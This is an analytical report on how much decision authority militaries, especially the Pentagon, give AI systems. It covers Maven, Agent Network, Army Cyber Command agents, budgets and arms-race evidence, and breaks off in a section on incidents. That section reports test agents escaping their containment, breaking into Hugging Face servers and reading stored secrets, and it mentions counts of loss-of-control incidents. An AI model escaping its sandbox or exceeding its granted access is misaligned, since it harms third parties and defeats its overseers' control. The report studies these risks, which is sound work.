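In October 2026, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology still described "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the department's own term, in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy required the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check whether it has since been amended.

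### Maven in the war with Iran

Maven is the most widely used targeting system for which there is public evidence. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to detect objects in drone video. The current platform, the Maven Smart System, runs on Palantir software and combines video with satellite images, maps and intelligence reports.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, describes how a user works with the system. Computer-vision models find a possible target in live video and put a yellow box around it. The user selects the target, looks at which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, and compares the options by criteria such as time to strike. This is level 2 because the system proposes and a person decides. Most of what CSIS describes uses specialised vision models and does not need an agent.

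More than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but not all of them choose targets. Edwards reports that the Pentagon has extended it to logistics, readiness and budget data, and the Marine Corps now files its situation reports through it. Counting every user as a case of military delegation would therefore be a mistake, as it would be for GenAI.mil.

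Defense officials said they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran (Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). The figure does not separate targets that a model found from targets that analysts had known about for years and then opened in Maven.

It is even less clear what the frontier models did. The Pentagon said it moved all of its work on Maven off Anthropic's models, which implies that Claude had done some of that work. According to SOAA, Admiral Bradley Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March that AI tools sifted large amounts of data in seconds so that people could decide which targets to engage. The use he described is level 1 or 2. Summarising 40 intelligence reports and ranking 40 buildings for attack could both fit his description, though a mistake in the ranking would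 be more likely to lead to a strike.

Some wartime uses of AI have little to do with choosing targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force special operations, credited an AI tool with saving many aircraft during the war (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). He said his command used its existing machine-learning tools out of necessity. The tool was used in combat, but what it was allowed to do by itself is unknown.

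### The agent tool for target options

In June 2026 the Department of War announced Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that CDAO leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, and that it will first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting.

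The Pentagon's Agent Network is most safely recorded as launched but not shown to be fielded. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, called it "warfighting AI at operational scale", but *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it "will undergo" testing and operational evaluation. Two older Army projects are at similarly early stages. COA-GPT, which helps soldiers draft plans of action, is a research testbed (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*), and the Army is still prototyping its new command-and-control system.

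If Agent Network works as described, it is at level 2 for the choice of target. It has more autonomy over what the commander sees. Suppose the agents find 200 developments in a night and turn six into options. The commander decides among the six, while software alone has set aside the other 194. The Danish welfare software has a similar split. A useful evaluation of Agent Network would have analysts review a sample of the developments the agents left out.

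Patrick Tucker, who covered the launch for Defense One, noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*). According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, some of that concern comes from research suggesting that models advising on military decisions tend towards escalation when time is short. A commander would find this tendency hard to notice if all six options shared it.

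### Agents in Army Cyber Command

Army Cyber Command has gone further towards letting agents act. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, with nearly a dozen staff, to build agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that by October the task force had "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team of agents. Such teams, which defend networks, are normally made up of people.

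Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's head, said the agents first train and operate in a sandbox, a closed copy of a network where mistakes do no damage. People check their work and retrain them, and over time the agents move to the Army's live network. The complete team is therefore still partly a plan, the sandbox work is a test, and the work on the live network is a limited fielded use.

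Eubank did not say whether the agents need permission before each action. People check the work before moving on to the next task, which fits level 3 if they check before the agent changes anything and level 4 or 5 if they check afterward. At level 5, an agent that only reads network logs poses little risk, but one that disconnects computers could cut off a unit in the middle of an operation.

He did say that the command intends to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", drawing on what people have learned from securing, defending and attacking networks. This is the clearest public statement by a US commander of a plan to give general-purpose agents more authority. The plan covers network operations, and there is no sign that any of these agents is allowed to attack a foreign network on its own.

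Eubank also said that none of the agents had strayed yet, but he did not say how many tasks they had done, so it is hard to judge how reassuring this is. The command also plans to run Project Griffin, a separate collection of agents to defend Army networks, and two companies were due to receive awards for it that week.

### The Government Accountability Office's review

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's use of AI in October 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, officials knew of 378 reported AI use cases across the department as of February, but told GAO that the true total was probably higher.

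The Pentagon's count of AI use cases is hard to compare with civilian counts because a use case can be any size, as in the Bank of England's survey, and organisations may divide their work into entries differently. Eleven federal agencies reported 1,110 use cases in 2024, up from 571 the year before, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Pentagon's total is about a third of the 2024 figure.

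The selected examples are more useful than the total. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one case each. *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes seven of the ten cases, and the table sorts those seven by stage. The authority levels are inferred from short descriptions.

| Example | What the AI does or would do | Stage | Likely authority level |
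|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors for the Army's XM30 fighting vehicle | Find and track enemy drones for the crew | Planned | 2 |
| CHAOS, for special operations | Let air and sea drones from different makers work together | In development | Unknown |
| US Cyber Command, with Johns Hopkins University | Agents gather data for cyber operations into one interface | In development | 1 or 2 |
| Marine Corps agents for battalions and smaller units | Help with decisions when a unit is out of contact | Under test | 2 |
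| Navy unmanned vessels | Recognise targets | Being introduced | Unknown |
| Space Force surveillance | Distinguish possible weapons from space debris | Being introduced | 2 |
| Intelligence imagery | Find military objects in satellite images and video | In use | 2 |

Only the imagery software is clearly in established use, and it does work similar to what Maven has done since 2017. The Marine Corps agents deserve more attention than their early stage suggests, because they are meant for use when no superior can check a decision. A lieutenant cut off from headquarters would still be in charge, but might have only the agent for advice.

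In the same survey, three of the ten respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and the other seven said someone would. In a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%. Because GAO chose the cases, the uncertainty is even greater, and GAO warned against generalising from them. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when a team may not have decided who will monitor what.

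Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Six had identified risks in operational use, which may be better than identifying none, since a team has to look for risks to find them. The principles are not binding rules. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, described them as "a memo" and not a department instruction.

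The division responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. That is one person for every 126 reported use cases; a full staff would have one for every 38. The ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because the armed services and defence agencies do most of the checking. But a council where they were meant to share problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of 64 planned pieces of work were unfinished in April 2026. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

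These findings bear mainly on how likely a failure is and how soon anyone would notice it. They are weaker evidence about delegation, because an understaffed office may be overseeing systems that only make recommendations. The survey ended in August 2025, before Hegseth's new strategy and Agent Network, though GAO updated its case summaries to March 2026.

A Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would produce better evidence. It would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon about unprompted autonomous actions and other worrying behaviour by their models within seven days of discovering that the matter is serious. The bill is still a proposal, and it covers only what contractors know, so a commander who stopped reading an agent's recommendations would not appear in any report.

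### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new military command for autonomous and robotic systems. An internal memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operational capability, when it can begin to do its job (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of a four-star commander by 7 January 2027. Congress must also authorise a new unified command.

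The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and to win the "cost exchange" by destroying expensive enemy equipment with inexpensive drones. It would bring scattered drone projects under one headquarters and shape careers in robotics. The memo also allows the defense secretary to "delegate available authorities" if Congress does not act. This phrase refers to powers that one official passes to another, not to an AI's authority to act.

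The published plan does not give AI any decision that a person makes now. An unmanned drone is not autonomous if a pilot in a trailer 20 kilometres away makes all its decisions. The command could still speed up the delegation of decisions to AI later. If it buys 300,000 drones and has 3,000 trained pilots, its commander will have a strong reason to let each pilot supervise many drones at once, and then to stop requiring the pilot to approve each target.

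The announcement is therefore a plan for more weapons, many of which may have narrow autonomy. An order would be stronger evidence for the arms-race pathway if it let the command's systems select targets without an operator across a whole theatre of war, or let software decide when to launch them.

### Human approval when targets arrive too fast

Pentagon strategy documents keep responsibility for decisions with military leaders and authorised staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Whether that preserves control depends on how much time people have to decide and what happens to a target that nobody has reviewed.

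Speed alone need not weaken human review of a target. Suppose a target takes an hour to prepare, with 55 minutes spent collecting images and reports and five spent on an officer's judgement. If AI cuts the collecting to one minute, the process takes six minutes and the officer still has five. This is the best case for "human decisions at machine speed", the goal that the U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* gives for the Army's command-and-control prototype.

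Faster collection also produces more targets to review. At five minutes each, one officer can judge 12 an hour. If 20 arrive in an hour, the commander can keep the review meaningful by bringing in a second officer or letting eight targets wait. Cutting each review to three minutes makes it weaker. Letting the system attack unless somebody objects would move the decision to level 4, and strikes would then go ahead when an overwhelmed officer didn't review them in time.

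There is some evidence that human reviews do get shorter. In April 2024, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that pace, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, the system was formally at level 2 but close to level 5 in practice.

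A short review can fail even when the reviewers are trying to get it right. In March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado returning from Iraq as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. They had the authority not to fire but no good way to find out in time that the classification was wrong.

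The 2,000 targets in 96 hours come to one every 2.9 minutes, but this pace can still leave time for careful review because many people review targets in parallel. With 50 teams working around the clock, each target would get an average of 2.4 hours. Radar sites and air bases don't move, so planners can study them and have lawyers check them months before a war. In an attack, unlike in a defence against incoming missiles, a target that nobody has approved can usually wait.

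For this reason, a high rate of strikes does not by itself show that human approval has become a formality. This argument is most convincing for fixed targets and much less convincing for a truck that will be gone in ten minutes. Armed forces long ago stopped requiring a person to approve each shot at an incoming missile. The US Navy has used Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot at missiles automatically, since 1980. People decide when to switch it on, and its task is narrow, so it is more like the trading algorithms that banks have used for decades than an agent that runs a military campaign.

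The reply is also incomplete, since a reviewer depends on what the system shows. Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. Reading them at two minutes a page would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days, so no reviewer can tell from experience what the software missed. An officer can check that the building in the yellow box is a depot, but can't easily find out that a report the software ranked low describes a school next door.

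Losing staff would make it harder for people to take decisions back from AI. CSET studied two possible uses of AI decision support, ammunition supply for artillery and the 72-hour cycle for planning each day's air missions. It concluded that AI could make both faster with fewer people while keeping human judgement. That may be true at first, but an air force that removed most of its planners and shortened the cycle to 12 hours could no longer return to manual planning during a war, even if it kept every human approval step.

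Armed forces could test their reviewers in the same way as banks, using false targets in exercises instead of bad payments, and count how many the reviewers catch when the pace doubles. They should also record what happens to targets that nobody reviews.

### Comparing military and civilian authority

The table lists the main military uses beside civilian ones. Counts of users, firms and drones can't be ranked against each other, but the authority levels can be compared.

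| Use | Published scale | Stage | Authority level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | More than 100,000 users | Fielded | 2 for targets |
| Agent Network | None | Launched, with tests to come | 2 by design |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | Number of agents unknown | Sandbox and limited live use | Unclear, probably 3 or above |
| Ukrainian drones with last-stage guidance | Numbers vary by source | Fielded | 3 for the attack |
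| GenAI.mil | About 1.7 million users by August 2026 | Fielded | Mostly 1 |
| Agents in UK financial firms | 80% of 196 firms | Fielded | Mostly 2 |
| Claude Code with full auto-approval | Over 40% of use among heavy users | Fielded | 4 or 5 |

GenAI.mil has about 17 times as many users as Maven, so even inside the US military, drafting is far more common than work connected with targets. In the public record, general-purpose AI has the most freedom in civilian software work, where people can usually undo a mistake. For their most consequential decisions, armed forces and banks both mostly limit AI to making recommendations.

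Military and civilian uses of AI differ far more in their stakes than in how much authority the AI has. A programmer who lets an agent edit files without review can restore yesterday's version, whereas an officer who accepts one wrong recommendation in Maven may order a strike that destroys a building and kills the people inside.

Commanders kept approval over targeting, which slightly favours the civilian pathway. If the arms-race pathway were dominant, we would expect some lapses in approval in a war with so many targets. Suppose the probability that officials would still describe targeting as level 2 is 0.85 if the civilian pathway is dominant and 0.7 if the arms-race pathway is, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.21. But the United States was not close to losing to Iran, so commanders had little need to give up approval, and officials would probably describe it as intact either way.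 Raising the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.85 to reflect this lowers the ratio to 1.06.

Army Cyber Command's plan to loosen its guardrails, by contrast, favors the military pathway. If the probability of such a plan is 0.5 under the civilian pathway and 0.65 under the military one, the ratio is 0.77. The difference should be modest because companies also give agents more freedom as they come to trust them. Combined with the two estimates for targeting, this ratio lowers the probability of the civilian pathway from 50% to 48% or 45%.

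Cyber operations are the best place to look for a larger change, because attacks arrive in seconds, Directive 3000.09 does not apply, and secrecy means that a lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. Suppose the probability of an army letting agents strike back at foreign networks without case-by-case review is 0.1 under the civilian pathway and 0.3 under the military one. Observing this would lower the probability of the civilian pathway from 50% to 25%, a far larger shift than any number of self-steering drones could justify.

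## How to test whether rivalry between states drives deployment

The arms-race pathway requires each side to give AI more authority, or drop a safeguard, because of what the other side has done or might do. Military use alone, however widespread, doesn't meet this requirement. An army might use AI to save staff time or destroy more targets with fewer shells, and it would have both reasons even if no other army had AI.

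### Four checks for an arms race

1. Timing: did one side's move follow the other's, and did it respond to it?
2. Stated reasons: do official documents justify the change by pointing to a rival?
3. Share of budget: is the state spending as if AI were decisive?
4. Mutual limits: would the state hold back if its rival did?

Dates alone are weak evidence for the first check. Suppose a defence ministry announces six AI projects a year at random times. Even if it ignores its rival, there is about a 63% chance that it will announce at least one in the 60 days after any given announcement by the rival. The content of the project therefore also has to match what the rival announced. A drone that can fly through jamming is a response to a jammer, but two chatbots launched in the same spring may both be responses to a better commercial model.

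Statements that cite rivalry are easy to find, because officials who want money have an incentive to mention a rival. They are more informative when officials use the rivalry to justify removing a particular rule. The budget share is probably the weakest check, because an army can give an AI system more authority at very little cost, for example by changing a setting so that the system no longer needs approval.

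Results of the fourth check are easy to misread, because a state's willingness to accept limits is a sign of restraint but also suggests that rivalry was its motive. On the arms-race account, each side would prefer that both automated less, so a state driven by rivalry should be interested in a limit that binds both sides and that it can verify. A state that rejects even such a limit probably wants AI for reasons other than rivalry.

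### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026) clearly passes the check on stated reasons. Hegseth refers to "the AI arms race" and tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, and may have meant agreement between offices rather than AI that does what people intend, but under either meaning he treats delay as the greater risk.

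His orders follow from that ranking. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and may waive any requirement that is not in statute. He wants to eliminate "blockers", including some in testing, evaluation and certification, and has said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks" (Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Officials must review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. AI contracts must permit "any lawful use", the demand behind the dispute with Anthropic. In October he was still asking officials "which rules can be signed away" without new legislation, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026).

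These orders weaken the checks a system must pass before soldiers use it, but none of them lets AI act without a commander's approval. The closest is the description of Agent Network as covering everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). But the launch notice in June limited the agents to proposing options.

The strategy is weaker evidence on timing. Hegseth mentions "adversaries" but doesn't name a rival state or a move he is responding to, and he describes the United States as already ahead. A classified annex may be more specific. He attributes the race only to the "accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in the American private sector. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has also given a reason for adopting AI that would apply even without a rival. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial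 Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that he says the department has long used too little AI and would gain in efficiency as well as in fighting power.

The strategy also ties military deployment to commercial competition through a deadline. Hegseth wants soldiers to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. If evaluators needed 90 days to test a model properly, they would have to cut two-thirds of the work or finish it after soldiers had started using the model. Competition between AI developers determines how often new models appear, so it would affect how often evaluators face that choice.

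### What the $54.6 billion covers

As proof of an arms race, commentators most often cite the Pentagon's request of $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, up from $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of it was in the base budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a special budget law that Congress would have to pass separately.

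Much of the money would not buy autonomous weapons. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion as follows:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share of the $53.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | 31% |
| Defence against enemy drones, at more than 250 sites | 14.4 | 27% |
| Logistics to keep the systems supplied under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
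| Software that lets autonomous systems work together | 4.5 | 8% |
| Training, staff and exercises | 4.3 | 8% |

The $4.5 billion for software matters most for how much authority machines are given, because it would pay for "intent-based tasking", in which an operator gives a goal and the machines work out how to reach it. The largest item, unmanned systems, could include drones that people steer by hand.

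The Pentagon also plans to spread the requested $53.6 billion over five years, according to the budget analyst Todd Harrison (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*), which would be about $10.7 billion a year if spread evenly. The "roughly $50 billion" that Hegseth asked for in October for autonomous systems is most likely the same money, so adding the two figures would count it twice. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) places his request within the $350 billion that the Pentagon wants through reconciliation, which also includes the $53.6 billion, although Military Times treats it as separate from the budget request.

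Congress had not approved the money by the autumn. In early September, the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) found that the committees supported the $1 billion in the base budget. A Senate committee wanted to withhold part of the group's funds, and part of Hegseth's travel budget, until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports. The House's budget resolution allowed only $60 billion for all defence reconciliation spending, mostly for munitions and current conflicts.

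On 19 November, Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reported that senators planned to move nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the ordinary budget, with drones among their priorities. It gave no figure for drones. Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen".

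What the Pentagon would give up is a better sign of its priorities than what it requests, because asking for extra money carries little political risk, while cutting an established programme makes enemies. Michael said in June that if reconciliation failed, the department would consider sacrificing some expensive conventional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

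The officials who presented the request gave mostly practical reasons for putting the money in reconciliation. They wanted flexibility over when to spend it, they saw it as a one-time increase, and the technology was changing quickly. The budget documents also cite lessons from recent wars. A government that saw cheap drones work in Ukraine would want its own even without a Chinese programme to match, so the request is only moderate evidence of rivalry.

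### Scharre's argument that the race is over adoption

Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025, he disputed that the United States and China are in an arms race over AI spending, since AI makes up only about 1% of the US defence budget. He calls it a competition to adopt AI. He argues from military history that the side that works out how to use a tank or an aeroplane gains more than the side that gets it first.

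Scharre spoke six months before the 2027 budget request. The table shows AI's share of the $1,450 billion the Pentagon requested, under different definitions of AI. The figures come from Department of War documents, including the *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) for the last row.

| What counts | Billions of dollars | Share of the request |
|---|---|---|
| The autonomy group's base budget only | 1.0 | 0.07% |
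| The autonomy group, with the $53.6 billion spread over five years | 11.7 | 0.8% |
| AI computing infrastructure, AI for deterrence and the strategy's lead projects | 48.9 | 3.4% |
| The autonomy group's full request | 54.6 | 3.8% |
| The two previous rows, plus other autonomous and remotely operated systems | 124.1 | 8.6% |

Scharre's 1% is still a fair figure for autonomy if the money is spread over five years, but it would be too high if Congress approved only the base budget. For AI as a whole, 1% would be too low if Congress granted the full request. The AI infrastructure figure is also uncertain. The department lists $46.0 billion, while the Congressional Research Service lists $29.5 billion for an "Artificial Intelligence Arsenal", possibly because the lower figure leaves out operating costs.

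The strongest opposing case rests on safety practices, not spending. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) debate how a race towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks, would affect relations between states. Miles Brundage argues there that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that companies already do. A defence ministry that cancelled half its tests would have a smaller AI budget and a more dangerous AI programme, so a low share of spending cannot rule out the kind of race that matters for loss of control.

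Beliefs can also drive a race without a real gap in capability. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, points out that leaders act on what they think a rival can do. Scharre adds that false beliefs could persist because governments can count each other's tanks but have no good way to compare their algorithms short of fighting.

The best reply to Brundage comes from James Fearon, who argues that AI will not free nuclear powers from their vulnerability to one another, because nobody could test a disarming first strike and the defender has many ways to hide or disperse its weapons. If he is right, invading a nuclear-armed country would be unsafe even if that country were far behind in AI. The United States, China and Russia would then seldom face the near-certain defeat that makes automation look worth the risk in the example from Hendrycks and colleagues. The argument does not apply to Ukraine,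 which has no nuclear weapons.

Scharre does warn of an "arms race in speed", in which armies remove people from decisions to keep up with faster opponents, as trading firms did. He expects this to take decades, partly because military institutions are conservative and many senior US officers want people to stay in control. His argument is therefore good evidence against a spending race in 2025 but much weaker evidence against the arms-race pathway.

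### Chinese procurement

Chinese purchases matter because a race needs at least two participants. Two studies from Georgetown University's CSET use the Chinese military's own purchasing notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and institutes were the leading suppliers, but many private companies and universities also won contracts. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) examines requests for proposals, in which the military describes what it wants, including tools for command and targeting.

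Both studies show strong demand and that China, like the United States, draws on its civilian AI industry. They don't show that China was responding to the Pentagon's current policy, because the contracts came before the January 2026 strategy. The contracts could be a response to earlier American projects such as Replicator, the 2023 plan to acquire thousands of cheap drones for potential use in the Pacific, but Replicator could itself have been a response to China. Both sides buy continuously, so almost any purchase comes soon after one by the other side, and timing alone can't show which side is responding.

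The notices, like the American contracts, don't show whether an officer has to approve a target. They also leave out classified purchases, so researchers can't use them to calculate a reliable share of the Chinese budget. Researchers could make the timing check much more precise by comparing successive Chinese requests for the same kind of system. The pathway predicts that later requests would drop a requirement for human confirmation after the United States fielded a faster system.

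### Russia and Ukraine

Moves and responses are far easier to trace in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The armies responded to enemy jamming with drones that steer themselves over the last stretch of flight. The timing and content of the response both match the jamming, so the motive is clear without a statement from either army. Military rivalry was plainly a cause of this narrow kind of autonomy.

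The same rivalry produced fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot in control. In October 2025, more than three years into the full-scale war, Scharre said that most of the drones in Ukraine were still remotely controlled and that they did not cooperate with one another in any real way.

This counts somewhat against the arms-race pathway, because both armies had strong reasons to automate and one was fighting for its country's survival. But they may have kept their pilots only because the software was still worse than they were. To find out, we would need to see what the armies did once drones could choose targets about as well as pilots. If commanders still required human approval then, despite losing battles, the pathway would look considerably weaker.

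### Limits that rivals have accepted

The United States and China have shown some restraint. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political statement with no inspections, but it covers a decision that could not be undone. It also fits the idea that each side would accept a limit if the other did.

After a summit between Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help stop a false alarm from growing into a flash war, but neither the channel nor the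 dialogue restricts what either military may automate. The result of the November exchange would be better evidence than the announcement of whether rivalry drives deployment, particularly if the two sides discussed military systems.

Limits on military AI would be hard to negotiate even between governments that wanted them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on ways to make military systems recognisable, such as giving them distinct hardware.

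Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting caps. They also note that New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. If governments let limits lapse on weapons they know how to count, their failure to agree on AI may reflect poor relations more than a particular eagerness to automate.

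### Do companies delegate because competitors do?

The civilian pathway also relies on competition, so the same checks should apply to it. Surveys can't show whether companies follow their competitors, because they rarely identify which company moved first. A better study would follow one industry. If an insurer began to let AI settle small claims without review, we could see whether its direct competitors did the same sooner than insurers in other countries that had access to the same models. That comparison would separate the effect of competition from the effect of better AI.

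Stated motives are easier to find in the memos chief executives sent to staff in 2025. Tobi Lütke of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told teams to show why AI could not do a job before asking for more people. Luis von Ahn of Duolingo, the language-learning company, wrote that he would rather accept occasional small losses of quality than move slowly and miss the moment. His reasoning resembles Hegseth's ranking of risks. But his main reason was the amount of teaching material Duolingo needed, and neither executive based his argument on a named competitor.

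Both memos, like Hegseth's order to log in to GenAI.mil, require people to use AI but don't specify what it may do without asking for approval. An employee who has to use AI to justify a new post might use it only to write drafts. The Claude Code users who turned off approval prompts probably did so because they found the prompts tiresome, and they might have done the same at a company with no competitors.

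Checking budgets adds little because a company, like an army, can drop an approval step without spending anything. Regulation can place the same limits on competing companies, as a treaty would on rival states. A bank that becomes less competitive by keeping human review should welcome a rule that requires every bank to keep it. Lobbying records could therefore help show whether companies cut oversight because of competition or would cut it anyway.

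Competition between AI developers is better documented. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its conditions included publicly acknowledging the change and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. This is almost exactly the mechanism that Brundage describes. However, the framework only permits such a change, and it concerns a developer's own safeguards, so it is more relevant to developer-internal failure than to delegation by customers.

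### Which form of competition is better documented

Rivalry between states is better documented than competition between companies as a reason for reducing oversight. Hegseth cited that rivalry in the same memo as the waivers, and he had the power to enforce them. The corporate evidence links competition to adoption fairly well, but rarely to the removal of a human check. Where people stopped approving an agent's actions, convenience explains the change at least as well as competition does.

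The evidence from the Pentagon is still incomplete because it does not show that a particular Chinese or Russian move caused a particular safeguard to be removed. Hegseth may sincerely believe he is in a race, but the only accelerating competitors he describes are American companies. The war in Ukraine does show states responding to each other's moves, though mainly in how drones steer.

The strategy should not get its own likelihood ratio, because it is the policy behind the demand that suppliers allow all lawful uses, which already received a ratio of 0.67, or 0.91 on a sceptic's estimates. The memo weakens the sceptic's argument that governments resist suppliers' limits with or without a race, because it ties the demand to a race and also loosens the department's own rules. A single ratio of about 0.8 for the strategy and the demand together seems reasonable, and would lower the probability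 of the civilian pathway from 50% to 44%. The ratio should fall much further if the Barrier Removal Board waived a requirement for human approval and cited a rival's system as the reason.

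## How to weigh incidents and withdrawals of authority

The record of incidents, and of the pauses and cancellations that followed them, is the best evidence of what happens when an AI system goes beyond its instructions and whether people can then take back the authority they gave it. People's reasons for delegating to AI do not show either of these things.

Counts of incidents vary widely. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or about 340 in total, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger from the security company Manifold that lists 59 publicly reported incidents for the 15 months to September 2026. The two organisations must have very different thresholds for an incident, so coding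 individual cases is safer than comparing totals.

### How to code an incident

1. Record where the AI was running: a developer's training or testing, an outside tester's systems, the live work of a company or civil agency, or a military operation. Ignore where the damage occurred.
2. Write down what people had authorised, including the instructions, the access they gave in practice and any safeguards they had switched off.
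3. Identify who suffered harm and whether anyone can undo it. If an agent prepared a harmful action but never took it, enter "near miss".
4. Find out who noticed first and how long it took.
5. Establish whether somebody stopped the system or it finished by itself.
6. Ask whether the incident would still have happened if people had set the system up as they intended, and whether it would have happened if the AI had followed its instructions. If the answer to both is no, record an error by people and an error by AI.

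The first step matters most for comparing pathways. If an army's cyber agent shut down a hospital's computers by mistake, the victims would be civilians, but the agent's authority would have come from the army.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, also wants investigators to find out whether the agent deceived people and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Those answers would help predict the next failure, but the six steps are enough to show which institution had delegated what.

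### The main cases of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran them with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, but the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets.

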